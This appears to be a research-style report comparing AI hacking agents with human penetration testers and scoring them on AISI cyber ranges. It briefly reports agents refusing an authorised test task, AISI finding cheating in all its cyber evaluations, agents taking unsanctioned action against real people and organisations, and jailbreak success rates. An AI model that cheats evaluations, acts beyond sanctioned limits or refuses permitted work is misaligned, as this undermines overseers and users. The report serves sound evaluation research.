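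ARTEMIS finished second, but only 5.2 points ahead of P2, less than the value of one critical finding. The published ratings of P4's 13 findings add up to 72 severity points, not the 64 in the results table. A total of 72 would put P4 only 1.4 points behind ARTEMIS. The better version of ARTEMIS seems to have performed like one of the top four people in this group. P1, the only professional to beat it, had done considerable research on the public part of the network before the timed test began.

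ARTEMIS also didn't exploit everything it reported. Full exploitation of its nine valid findings would have earned 58 complexity points, but it got 41.2. The difference is exactly the penalty for confirming but not exploiting two of its five critical findings, the one in the name servers and one in outdated remote-login software. Other combinations would give the same total, but these two were the hardest to exploit.

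The six existing agents were Codex, Claude Code, MAPTA, Incalmo, and CyAgent run with two different models. Only Codex and the two CyAgent set-ups produced any findings. Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task. ARTEMIS got the same underlying models to cooperate without any special trick, so their lack of findings reflects the models' safety training and the wording of the prompts. Incalmo, which did so well on MHBench, stalled during early reconnaissance and found nothing, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its rigid structure. This is the best evidence so far for the complaint about fixed action sets, since Incalmo's toolkit suited its own test networks but failed on a network that wasn't designed for it.

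On the university network, GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, so the scaffold made a large difference to the same model. On the Cybench puzzles, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% with GPT-5 and CyAgent 45.9%, a gap the researchers attributed to chance. A scaffold that organises long work adds little on a puzzle with a known target. Part of ARTEMIS's advantage on the network came from working for longer. According to Jones, Codex stopped after 17 minutes, while ARTEMIS was still submitting valid findings after eight and a half hours.

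### Eighteen dollars an hour, or fifty-nine

The version of ARTEMIS that finished second cost $59 an hour, or $944 for its 16 hours. The study's abstract reports the second-place finish alongside a cost of $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, but the $18 figure is for the GPT-5 version, which finished seventh.

The $60 hourly rate for a professional comes from dividing an average American salary of about $125,000 by the hours in a working year. Clients pay more. Slashdot's *AI Hackers Are Coming Dangerously Close to Beating Humans*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal article, gives the usual price as $2,000 to $2,500 a day, or about $250 to $310 an hour, and the researchers paid their testers about $200 an hour. On these figures, the better version of ARTEMIS was considerably cheaper than a hired tester, and the researchers' comparison understated the difference.

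The $59 covers only the use of the models, not the work of watching ARTEMIS for all 16 hours or sorting its valid reports from its false ones. A company that ran an agent on its working systems would probably want to pay for both.

### False reports and missed weaknesses

The ten professionals submitted 71 findings, of which 69 were valid. The better version of ARTEMIS had two of its 11 findings rejected and the other version had five of 11 rejected, even though the triager had checked them all. In one case, ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked because the web server returned "OK", when the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have noticed this at once. The triager could repeat the original mistake because it had only an outsider's view of the machines, without the owner's access that AEGIS could use to confirm its successes.

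False reports neither earned nor lost points. A blogger who reviewed the study in *Journal Club* (2025) objects that each one takes up an expert's time, and re-scored the results by multiplying every total by the tester's share of valid reports. The blogger also reduced the points for weaknesses that are hard to exploit, arguing that attackers avoid them. With both changes, ARTEMIS drops from second to fifth. With only the accuracy penalty applied to the original totals, it gets about 78 points and comes fourth. Most of the argument is about how much difficulty should count. The blogger's ranking better suits a company that wants to fix its worst problems, but rewarding difficulty makes sense for a researcher who wants to know how sophisticated AI attackers have become.

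The most serious weakness ARTEMIS overlooked was on several Windows computers connected to TinyPilot, a device for controlling a computer through a web page. The page required no password, and eight of the ten professionals used it to take control. ARTEMIS, which works with text commands and handles graphical pages badly, instead looked up known flaws in TinyPilot, reported two minor configuration errors and moved on. Relying on text helped once, when both versions of ARTEMIS got into an old management server. The professionals gave up on that server because its encryption was so outdated that modern browsers would not load the page.

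The researchers then tested whether ARTEMIS could have found four weaknesses that it had missed. They gave the GPT-5 version five levels of hints, the weakest being only the host's name, and allowed up to two hours for each attempt. It found each weakness at least once and succeeded in eight of the 20 attempts. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS has more trouble recognising a weakness than exploiting it. Stronger hints did not always help, however. ARTEMIS found the TinyPilot weakness with a medium hint and with only the host's name, but failed with the strongest hint. Luck probably explains much of this unevenness, because ARTEMIS had only one attempt at each weakness per hint level.

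According to an appendix, the team designed a second version of the scaffold after analysing how P2 had attacked the network. It is unclear whether the scored runs used that version. If they did, ARTEMIS benefited indirectly from a professional's work on the same target, just as Cochise benefited from the walkthrough used to make its list of user names.

### Little Active Directory and few moves between hosts

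Hardly any of the work concerned Active Directory. Users log in through a Linux-based version of Kerberos, the ticket system that Active Directory also uses, and Active Directory doesn't appear in any title in the published list of findings. The closest findings are two reports by P10 about settings that make it easier to intercept or misuse Windows logins. Several professionals tried to intercept such logins, but there was no domain administrator account whose capture would have decided the test. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether ARTEMIS could take over a typical company's Windows domain.

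The study also involved less movement from host to host than its size suggests. Each tester could reach thousands of machines directly from the starting point, and could score well by finding separate weaknesses without using one machine to attack another. Some professionals did use stolen passwords to raise their privileges or enter other systems, and P2 received credit for showing that one credential worked on several systems.

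ARTEMIS made a similar claim about reused credentials, and the reviewers rejected it. They also rejected its claim to have accessed a database through a shared folder. These were its only two rejected reports, and the only two whose titles describe using one gain to get another. Lin and colleagues likewise observed that the best professionals tended to build on a foothold, while ARTEMIS submitted the finding and moved on to the next.

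The scoring gave ARTEMIS little reason to do otherwise. A critical finding with a detection rating of 4 and an exploitation rating of 8, given for combining several weaknesses, earns 20 points, while two default passwords earn 28 and take minutes. The study is good evidence that an AI agent can search a large and varied network, but weak evidence about lateral movement.

### What a live network offers and what it lacks

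The weaknesses on Stanford's network built up over the years as people connected devices, forgot them and left passwords unchanged. The valid findings include a controller for smart lights, a temperature monitoring system and a research server that was hosting malware. A range designer would be unlikely to think of all these. The network also had so many hosts that the agents had to choose where to look. There were no public walkthroughs, so memorized answers are much less of a concern than on GOAD, although any model's training data includes default passwords and well-known software flaws.

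Nobody has a complete list of the weaknesses on a live network. The professionals found 49 different ones. The better version of ARTEMIS found at most nine of these (18%), and the most productive professionals found at most 13 each (27%). These percentages count only known weaknesses. The true total is larger, and the overlap between testers gives some indication of how much larger.

The overlap between two testers' findings can be used to estimate the total number of weaknesses, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one tester finds 12 weaknesses and another finds 10, with three in common. The second tester found a quarter of the first tester's weaknesses, so those 10 findings may be a quarter of all the weaknesses, which suggests a total of about 40 (12 × 10 / 3). Together they found 19, so about 21 remain. The estimate assumes that all weaknesses are equally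 easy to find, but both testers tend to find the easy ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

Most of the professionals found the same two weaknesses, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. P1 and P4 had 13 valid findings each and, judging by the titles, almost none in common. This suggests that there were many weaknesses no tester found. Lin and colleagues don't estimate how many, and any estimate would be rough because the testers searched in such different ways. The absence of a finding therefore doesn't show that the network was safe at that point.

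Because there was no answer key, the scores also depend on judgement. The researchers rated severity and difficulty, partly in consultation with the university. P1 reported a directory server that answered queries without a login, which was rated low severity and earned 4 points. ARTEMIS reported the same type of weakness together with a credential, which was rated critical and earned 10. The credential may justify the difference, but those 6 points are more than the gap between second and third place.

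Nobody can repeat the study under the same conditions, because the university fixed the reported weaknesses before publication. The models in ARTEMIS date from 2025 and newer ones are much stronger, so an agent today could probably do at least as well on such a network. However, there is no way to measure the improvement. The researchers plan to build copies of the environment that others can run, which would solve this problem, though the copies would be somewhat less realistic.

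### Ten hours, ten people and defenders who stood aside

The professionals had up to ten hours of active work, while most penetration tests take one to two weeks, which the researchers list as a limitation. The short time probably favoured ARTEMIS, which can scan many hosts at once, over people who would have spent a second week building on what they found in the first. P1, the only professional with a head start on reconnaissance, won, which also suggests that more time would have helped the professionals. ARTEMIS would also have used extra time, but its last six hours went unscored, so it is hard to tell how quickly it would have run out of new findings.

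The IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked, so the study did not test whether an agent can avoid detection. Eight sub-agents scanning in parallel are noisy, and a real defender might have cut ARTEMIS off in the first hour. The professionals also scanned noisily, so the ranking might have been the same on a defended network, but it would take a different test to show that AI agents could do the same damage there. The researchers hope to connect their recording system to defensive tools. Sperisen and colleagues likewise argue that evaluations now need active defenders.

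Armadin (2026), which sells autonomous attack software, says its agents spent three days attacking an unnamed institution's live network while another firm's security team responded, and found 38 validated attack paths. The announcement advertises both firms and includes no human testers for comparison.

The study covers one university, and a computer science department with thousands of Unix machines is unlike most companies. It also compares ARTEMIS with only ten professionals. If they were a random sample, beating nine of them would be consistent with ARTEMIS beating anywhere from about 56% to nearly all such professionals, and that range doesn't account for luck in its single run. The researchers concede that the sample is too small for statistical tests.

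The meaning of "better than most professionals" also depends on who took part. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) describes NeuroGrid, a hacking competition held in November 2025 in which 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision competed with 958 human teams on 36 puzzles. The AI teams solved 3.2 times as many puzzles as the human teams overall but only 1.69 times as many among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team.

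The researchers answer these objections mainly by pointing to the study's realism, since no other AI evaluation had put agents and professionals on a live network. A year later, this is still nearly true of published research. A review of 111 studies, summarised in Help Net Security's *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (2026), found evidence mostly from puzzles, laboratories and ranges, with one comparison against professionals on a live network of about 8,000 hosts. The live setting is a good reason to believe that agents can find serious weaknesses in a working network, but it does not make the ranking of 15 testers any more precise.

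## The Last Ones: counting steps along a planted attack path

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, runs one model after another on the same simulated company network, called The Last Ones. This makes the test repeatable, unlike the Stanford one. Its designers built in a route to the goal and divided it into 32 steps, so a run that never reaches the goal still gets a score.

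### The network and its rules

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the network has about 20 hosts in four subnets, and a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack. *Cyber Ranges for AI*, a sales page from the security company SpecterOps, quotes AISI thanking the firm for designing and building its ranges.

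The model starts with access to the network, as in an assumed breach, and must copy sensitive data out of a protected internal database. This requires mapping the network, exploiting weaknesses, stealing credentials, moving between hosts and some reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones.

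In the simple scaffold, the model reasons, runs a command, reads the output and repeats, using the tools of Kali Linux and some extra security software. It learns whether it has completed the whole attack but gets no feedback on partial progress. Because the model writes its own commands, Tung and colleagues' complaint about fixed action sets does not apply. Their complaint about Active Directory applies at most partly, since reverse engineering is a different skill from reusing Windows logins. The models still work as black-box tools.

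The network has no defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alerts, so it can scan every host as noisily as it likes. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026), AISI therefore concludes only that a model that finishes the range can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access. AISI leaves open whether the model could attack a well-defended network.

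*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), acknowledges that the planted path is another difference from a real network. A model that gets stuck on The Last Ones always has a way forward, whereas a tester at Stanford could spend hours on a host that had no weakness.

### Steps completed at a given budget

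AISI measures effort in tokens, the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write. Each run may use up to 100 million of them. The score is the average number of steps completed by the time the model has used a given number of tokens:

S(t) = (1/n) Σ kᵢ(t)

Here n is the number of runs, and kᵢ(t) is the number of steps run i has completed after t tokens. Plotting S(t) against t gives a curve for each model, and the headline score is the value of S(t) at 100 million tokens.

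Every model would have scored zero on a pass-or-fail test until April 2026, but counting steps revealed differences between them long before that. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack but averaged 16 steps, more than any other model AISI had tested up to then. The curve also shows how quickly a model gets through the early part of the attack, which matters to anyone worried about attackers with little money.

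The average number of steps doesn't show how many runs completed the attack. Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish, completed 3 of 10 runs in April and averaged 22 steps. The three complete runs account for 96 of the 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18. Ten runs that all stopped at step 22 would have the same average, but a company would view them quite differently because none completed the attack. Singer and colleagues' Success metric would record only that Mythos Preview had finished at least once. The two measures are more useful together.

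### Unequal steps in a fixed order

The steps vary in difficulty. Scanning a subnet might take an expert a few minutes and reverse-engineering a program might take hours, so a model that averages 16 steps has not necessarily done half of the 20 hours' work. Likewise, a gain from 11 steps to 16 may be a larger or smaller advance than a gain from 16 to 21.

The steps also form a chain, so one hard step blocks everything after it. A model that cannot pass step 12 scores 11 even if it could easily do the remaining twenty. The early version of Mythos Preview got stuck this way on Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, which includes industrial control equipment. It stopped in the ordinary office-computer sections, and AISI points out that its failure to complete the range therefore does not show whether it is bad at attacking industrial systems.

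A stall also doesn't show what the model lacked. AISI says the curves cannot distinguish a model without the skill for a particular step from one that cannot keep up its planning over a long attack. Evaluators could test this by giving the model the result of the blocked step, such as a stolen credential, and letting it continue. If it then got through the next ten steps, it probably lacked one skill. If it soon stalled again, weak planning would be a more likely explanation. They could also set the blocked step as a separate task, though a model may manage a step in isolation and still not recognize that it is needed in the middle of an attack.

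Counting steps along a planted path has another weakness, which grows as models improve. The count works well when the model follows the designers' route, but a model that found an unintended shortcut to the database could achieve the goal while skipping many of the steps. The designers would then have to decide how to score that run.

### From 16 steps to complete attacks

| Model | Result published | Average steps | Complete runs |
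|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early checkpoint | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May 2026 | chart only | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | chart only | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* distinguishes an early internal checkpoint (saved version) of Mythos Preview from the much stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. The later checkpoint was also the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. A Mythos Preview score quoted without its checkpoint could be off by a factor of two.

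Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 runs, based on AISI's announcement at the end of April. Two weeks later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 3 of 10. The later figure is preferable, but the choice hardly matters because ten runs are too few to support such fine distinctions. Two models that each finish 45% of the time would differ by three or more complete runs in about a quarter of such comparisons. Even the gap between the two Mythos checkpoints would therefore be weak evidence by itself, though the results on Cooling Tower make it more convincing.

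GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, had announced that its Kimi K3 would be one too. Kimi K3's one complete run raised its average, but its other nine runs averaged about 15 steps, close to Opus 4.6's average.

UK AISI and CAISI report that four closed-weight models had already finished the range by then. The best two, which the report does not name, did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. If these are the same models, their failed runs averaged about 22 steps. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so the scores measure what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

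So many runs now complete The Last Ones that it no longer separates the strongest models well. AISI has since built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as having stronger security controls and no planted route.

### How the token budget changes the result

Rereading uses up much of a 100-million-token budget, because the model goes back over much of its history at every turn. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues estimate that a run of 250 turns uses up to about 16 million tokens. At that rate, 100 million tokens would last about 1,500 turns. The history also becomes longer than the model can read at once, which is 200,000 tokens for some models, so the scaffold replaces older parts with a summary that the model writes. Without these summaries, the large budget would be of little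 use.

A small token budget can produce a misleading ranking. In AISI's July comparison, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, so an evaluation that stopped there would have ranked it first. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, while Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps.

McFadyen and colleagues examined whether five models had stopped improving by the end of the budget. They took the gain in score between 50 and 100 million tokens, as a percentage of the 32 steps, and divided it by log₁₀ 2 to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They counted a model as having levelled off if the result was below one percentage point. With five runs, one extra step in one run adds about 2.1 points on this scale (0.625 / 0.301), so a model levelled off only if none of its runs completed another step in the second half of the budget.

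Three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, so their scores at that point are lower bounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, had levelled off, apparently at the limit of its ability. The later Mythos checkpoint had also levelled off, but at a high average, probably in part because its finished runs had no steps left to complete.

AISI has more data on budgets from its narrow tasks, 96 self-contained challenges that each test one skill, such as breaking into a website or defeating a cipher. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, AISI found that about 8% of the tasks it ran were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5%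 of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is a little over five points per doubling, so the next five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

Extra tokens used to make little difference because older models lost track of what they were doing or could not recover from mistakes. Models released from November 2025 onwards can benefit from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. A small fixed budget therefore understates the newest models' abilities most and makes progress look slower than it is.

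AISI still uses a small budget of 2.5 million tokens per narrow task, but only to track progress over time. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that it could not measure a trend. The limit understates what GPT-5.5 can do, since the model solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the limit and all six on every attempt without it.

The right budget depends on the length of the task. The Decoder's *Standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* reports that, across 78 AISI cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, the time a human expert needs predicted how many tokens an AI agent used. Irregular also suggests looking at cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeeded. It is high at small budgets, where almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra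 tokens go mostly to runs that will fail anyway. A 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, so cost rarely justifies stopping at a tenth of that budget.

An attacker could also divide 100 million tokens among ten short runs. This is probably a bad idea on a 32-step chain, since every run restarts at step 1. McFadyen and colleagues did not test it on The Last Ones, but on three other benchmarks where work builds up over a run, ten short attempts overtook a single long one only near the largest budgets.

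Many published scores cannot be interpreted this way because they are reported without a token budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 sources that report results on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 did not state one.

### Narrow tasks and the range

Models that do better on AISI's narrow tasks generally do better on The Last Ones, though this pattern is less reliable among models of similar strength.

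| Model | On the narrow tasks | On The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6 | Level with Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5 | Below Sonnet 4.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | Slightly ahead of Mythos Preview | Behind the later Mythos checkpoint |

Opus 4.5 came out about three months before Opus 4.6, so GLM-5.2 is roughly one model generation weaker on the range than on the narrow tasks. The narrow-task result looks solid. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels, and the American centre CAISI, using its own evaluations, also put the model's cyber capabilities close to those of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The smaller budget on the narrow tasks doesn't explain the gap between the range and narrow-task results, because GLM-5.2 also matched Opus 4.6 when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per narrow task.

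The open-weight models may be worse at sustaining a long attack. Alternatively, GLM-5.2 may have lacked a single skill that it needed just after step 11, which would explain its whole five-step deficit to Opus 4.6. Both explanations fit the data, and only a run that started beyond that obstacle could decide between them. AISI has few ranges, so it treats this one as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks, although it says its other ranges gave broadly similar results.

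The narrow tasks leave little room to measure further progress by the best models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports success rates on the expert-level tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference too small to mean much. Both models also solve nearly all of the long narrow tasks, the longest of which would take a human expert about 12 hours.

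A 32-step chain magnifies small differences in reliability. If every step were equally hard, a model would need a 96.3% chance of getting past each one to finish 3 runs in 10, and 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. A test of single skills would need thousands of attempts to detect that gap dependably, yet the gap doubles the number of complete attacks. The steps are not equally hard, as the stalls show, but the effect doesn't depend on that assumption. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved on AISI's puzzles partly by solving the same ones more consistently, which is the kind of improvement that a long chain magnifies.

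Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, even though it never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, for any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. The most capable models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. The weaknesses along the planted path evidently don't require exploit writing at that level, so a complete run is poor evidence that a model could break into a network whose software has no easy flaws.

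## Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted attack path

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, has much stronger security than The Last Ones and has no planted attack path. On 1 December AISI reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

### The network and its defences

AISI built Zero Energy with SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority, helped review the network's security architecture. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

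The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which summarises AISI's technical report, describes three Active Directory forests, one each for the corporate offices, network management and research. A forest is a group of one or more domains that trust one another. Separate forests do not trust each other unless someone sets up a trust between them, so a domain administrator in the corporate forest has no automatic rights in the research forest.

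Several of the defences close routes that intruders commonly use. Administrators do their privileged work from a dedicated workstation, so their credentials should not turn up in the memory of an ordinary server, as one did in the clerk's workstation example. Computers sign or encrypt their internal traffic, which makes it harder to intercept a login or redirect it to another machine. Employees use single sign-on, so one central service checks their identity for many applications. Endpoint protection software, which four of GOAD's five servers also had, looks for malicious programs on individual machines and blocks them.

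Each run began on a Kali Linux machine that could reach the network but had no login for any domain. The model had to recover the NT hash of the research domain's built-in Administrator account. An NT hash is a scrambled form of a password that Windows stores. An attacker can often log in with the hash directly, so the Administrator's hash gives control of the research domain's Windows systems. AISI told the models this objective but gave them no hints.

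According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report from cursdeguvernare.ro, a run succeeded only if the model supplied the correct hash. The hash is practically impossible to guess, so a mistaken claim of success, like the ones ARTEMIS submitted at Stanford, would have scored nothing.

One of Tung and colleagues' complaints, about fixed action sets, does not apply because the models could write their own tools. The models were black-box attackers, though, and the goal and most of the defences centre on Active Directory.

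### Twenty-three successes in 23 completed runs

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Between 10 and 13 November, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens, which would have fit within the 100 million AISI allowed on The Last Ones. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Even if that run counted as a failure, GPT-6 Astra would have succeeded in 92% of its attempts.

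Twelve successes in a row rule out a model that usually fails and occasionally succeeds, which a best-of-five measure like Singer and colleagues' Success could not do. They do not prove that the model never fails, because a model with a 78% chance of success per run would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78^12).

The two Astra models cannot be ranked by their success rates, so only time and cost separate them. GPT-6.2 Astra took a little over a third as long as the other model and cost about 40% as much. Neither figure measures skill alone, because the time depends partly on how fast the servers generate text and the cost depends on OpenAI's prices. At the usual rates, $168 would buy less than an hour of a professional tester's work, though, as with ARTEMIS, this figure covers only model usage.

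Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. AISI had raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout the year, but progress still exceeded them.

Success on Zero Energy is all or nothing, so a model that missed only the last step of the attack would get the same result as one that never left its starting machine. GPT-5.6 Sol could not finish under these conditions, but its score of zero doesn't measure how close it came. The change between Sol, which OpenAI released in July, and GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, may therefore have been less sudden than it looks.

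### Original research by the models

Happe considers much of a penetration tester's work to be recognising familiar misconfigurations, but Zero Energy required more than that. AISI writes that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them and combined what they learned from different systems. They also built new tools and repaired existing ones.

The models' work drew on protocol analysis, research into operating-system internals, and cryptography. Protocol analysis is the study of the messages that programs exchange, including what a server checks and what it accepts without checking. Research into operating-system internals examines how Windows works beneath the functions that users and administrators see. Cryptography is the mathematics behind passwords, signatures and encrypted traffic.

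Attacking a hardened network takes such knowledge because public tools may not work on it. For example, a tool written for networks that do not sign their traffic fails on one that requires signatures. An attacker who only knows how to run the tool is then stuck, but one who understands the protocol can work out why the server rejected the message and whether any other message would get through. Most such investigations lead nowhere, so the attacker also has to judge when to drop an idea.

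AISI had not seen this behaviour on any of its earlier ranges, partly because it built them with known weaknesses, and a model that can get through with one of those has little need to invent a technique. The comparison with Sol, which failed every time on the same network, is better evidence that the models themselves have changed.

The models could not have recalled published solutions, as they might have on GOAD, because the network was new and no walkthroughs of it existed. AISI also gave them no internet access during the runs. They still had their general knowledge of Windows and published attacks, as a human researcher would.

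### What changes without a planted path

SpecterOps advertises its ranges for AI as having "known completion paths". A model that succeeds on such a range has found either a weakness the designers planted or one they overlooked. The designers decide how hard the planted weaknesses are to find, and they tend to choose ones they know from their own work. On Zero Energy, every successful route is one that experienced designers were trying to prevent, or at least did not have in mind, so a success there is much more impressive.

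The lack of a planted attack path also makes a failure harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, a model that gets stuck has missed something, because a way forward always exists. Before anyone had solved Zero Energy, a failed run could have meant that the model was too weak or that the network had no usable weakness. GPT-6 Astra's success showed that the network could be solved, so Sol's failures meant that it had missed a way through. If AISI builds a harder range of this kind and every model fails, the ambiguity will return, and human experts may have to attack the range for long enough to show whether it can be solved.

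AISI also gave up the step count it had used in The Last Ones, where the route was divided into 32 steps and evaluators could rank models that never finished. Nobody can divide an unknown route into steps in advance. Evaluators could instead give credit for general milestones, such as the first valid login, the first administrator account or the first access to another forest. However, a model might reach the goal without some of these, or reach more of them than another model without being closer to the goal.

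The designers still do not know every route through the network. The 23 successful runs could have used anywhere from one route to 23. If they all relied on the same weakness, repairing a single setting might make the network hard again, but if they relied on many, the defences have a deeper problem. Whether the runs shared a weakness matters more to a defender than how often they succeeded. Evaluators can investigate this by closing the routes the models used and running the same models again. The number of new routes found in each round would give a rough idea of how many remain.

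The lack of an intended route also makes cheating harder to define. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. On a range with a planted path, the designers can ask whether a model avoided the work they intended, but on Zero Energy they want to see unexpected routes. The remaining rule is that the model may attack only the simulated network, not the equipment that runs it or anything outside. AISI monitored the models separately to keep them within the limits of the test. It had reason to, because AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in a routine cyber evaluation earlier in the year.

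### The router error

AISI intended the models to start outside the protected part of the network and break into its external hosts first, but a misconfigured router in the range made this unnecessary. The attacker's machine could disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, and the router let them through, so the models could reach the internal services and domain controllers directly, although they still had no login. AISI describes this as "assumed compromise", the same kind of start that Cochise had on GOAD.

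The error weakens the conclusion that the models could break into such a company from the internet, and it may also weaken conclusions about lateral movement. The three forests and the barriers between them were supposed to force an attacker to advance in stages, but a model that could contact the domain controllers from its own machine may have been able to skip some of them. Even so, an attacker with a connection to the internal network and no credentials obtained full control of a protected domain every time, without human help.

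AISI wanted to know whether models can defeat a network that follows good practice, and an accidental gap in the perimeter doesn't test that. One could still argue that the router error should count as a legitimate weakness, because real companies misconfigure their routers, AISI did not plant the error, and an attacker who noticed it would use it. The organisers of CIDeX made similar mistakes, and AEGIS found open ports and loose firewall rules there that nobody had intended. On a range without a planted path, the designers' mistakes become part of the test, and they may learn of them only when a model gets in.

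AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This would separate the ability to get in from the ability to attack from inside, which the current result combines. If a model succeeded from inside but failed from outside, that would show that getting in was the obstacle.

### What the other limits affect

AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still succeeds, but a single harmful answer helps an attacker much less than 15 hours of cooperation, and OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky. Removing the safeguards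 was the right choice for measuring capability, since a clever attacker may find a way around them and the developers of other models may not add any.

Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, disconnected machines or reset passwords. This weakens any conclusion about a company with a good security team. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, AISI had said in April that it wanted future ranges to include both endpoint detection and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has something like endpoint detection but no real-time incident response.

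GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted almost two days, so a security team that noticed something odd on the first morning would have plenty of time to act. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run would fit into one night. The models also did not need to avoid detection. In Irregular's tests of isolated skills, GPT-6 Astra got full marks on network attacks but scored only 52% on evasion, against 51% for Sol. GPT-6 Astra was better than Sol at breaking in but about the same at hiding.

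AISI also turned off virtualization-based security, a Windows feature that keeps sensitive data in a separate, protected area of memory. It did so because the feature worked badly on the range's computers, which were virtual machines. One part of the feature, Credential Guard, prevents an intruder who controls a computer from reading the login secrets of other people who have used it. Logins are easier to steal without it, so the result is weaker evidence about companies that use it. Credential Guard does not protect the account database on a domain controller, where the target hash is kept, so it could have hindered the models only on the way to that server, and only if their route involved taking credentials from memory.

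The range's software had no security updates from September 2026 or later. The models may have used flaws that the manufacturers have since fixed. If so, those attacks would fail against a company that installs updates promptly. Many companies take months to install them, so the older software is realistic for those companies.

Zero Energy's size and design make the result an uncertain guide to attacks on ordinary companies. The network is small, so the models had far fewer places to look than the agents at Stanford, which faced about 8,000 hosts. It also runs entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services to check identities and provide security tools, so the result offers little evidence about attacks on those services. But the range also has no old, forgotten equipment and no real users. At Stanford, neglected devices with default passwords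 were among the easiest ways in, and employees who click on malicious attachments also help attackers. A large, untidy company may therefore be easier to enter than Zero Energy, even if its network is harder to understand.

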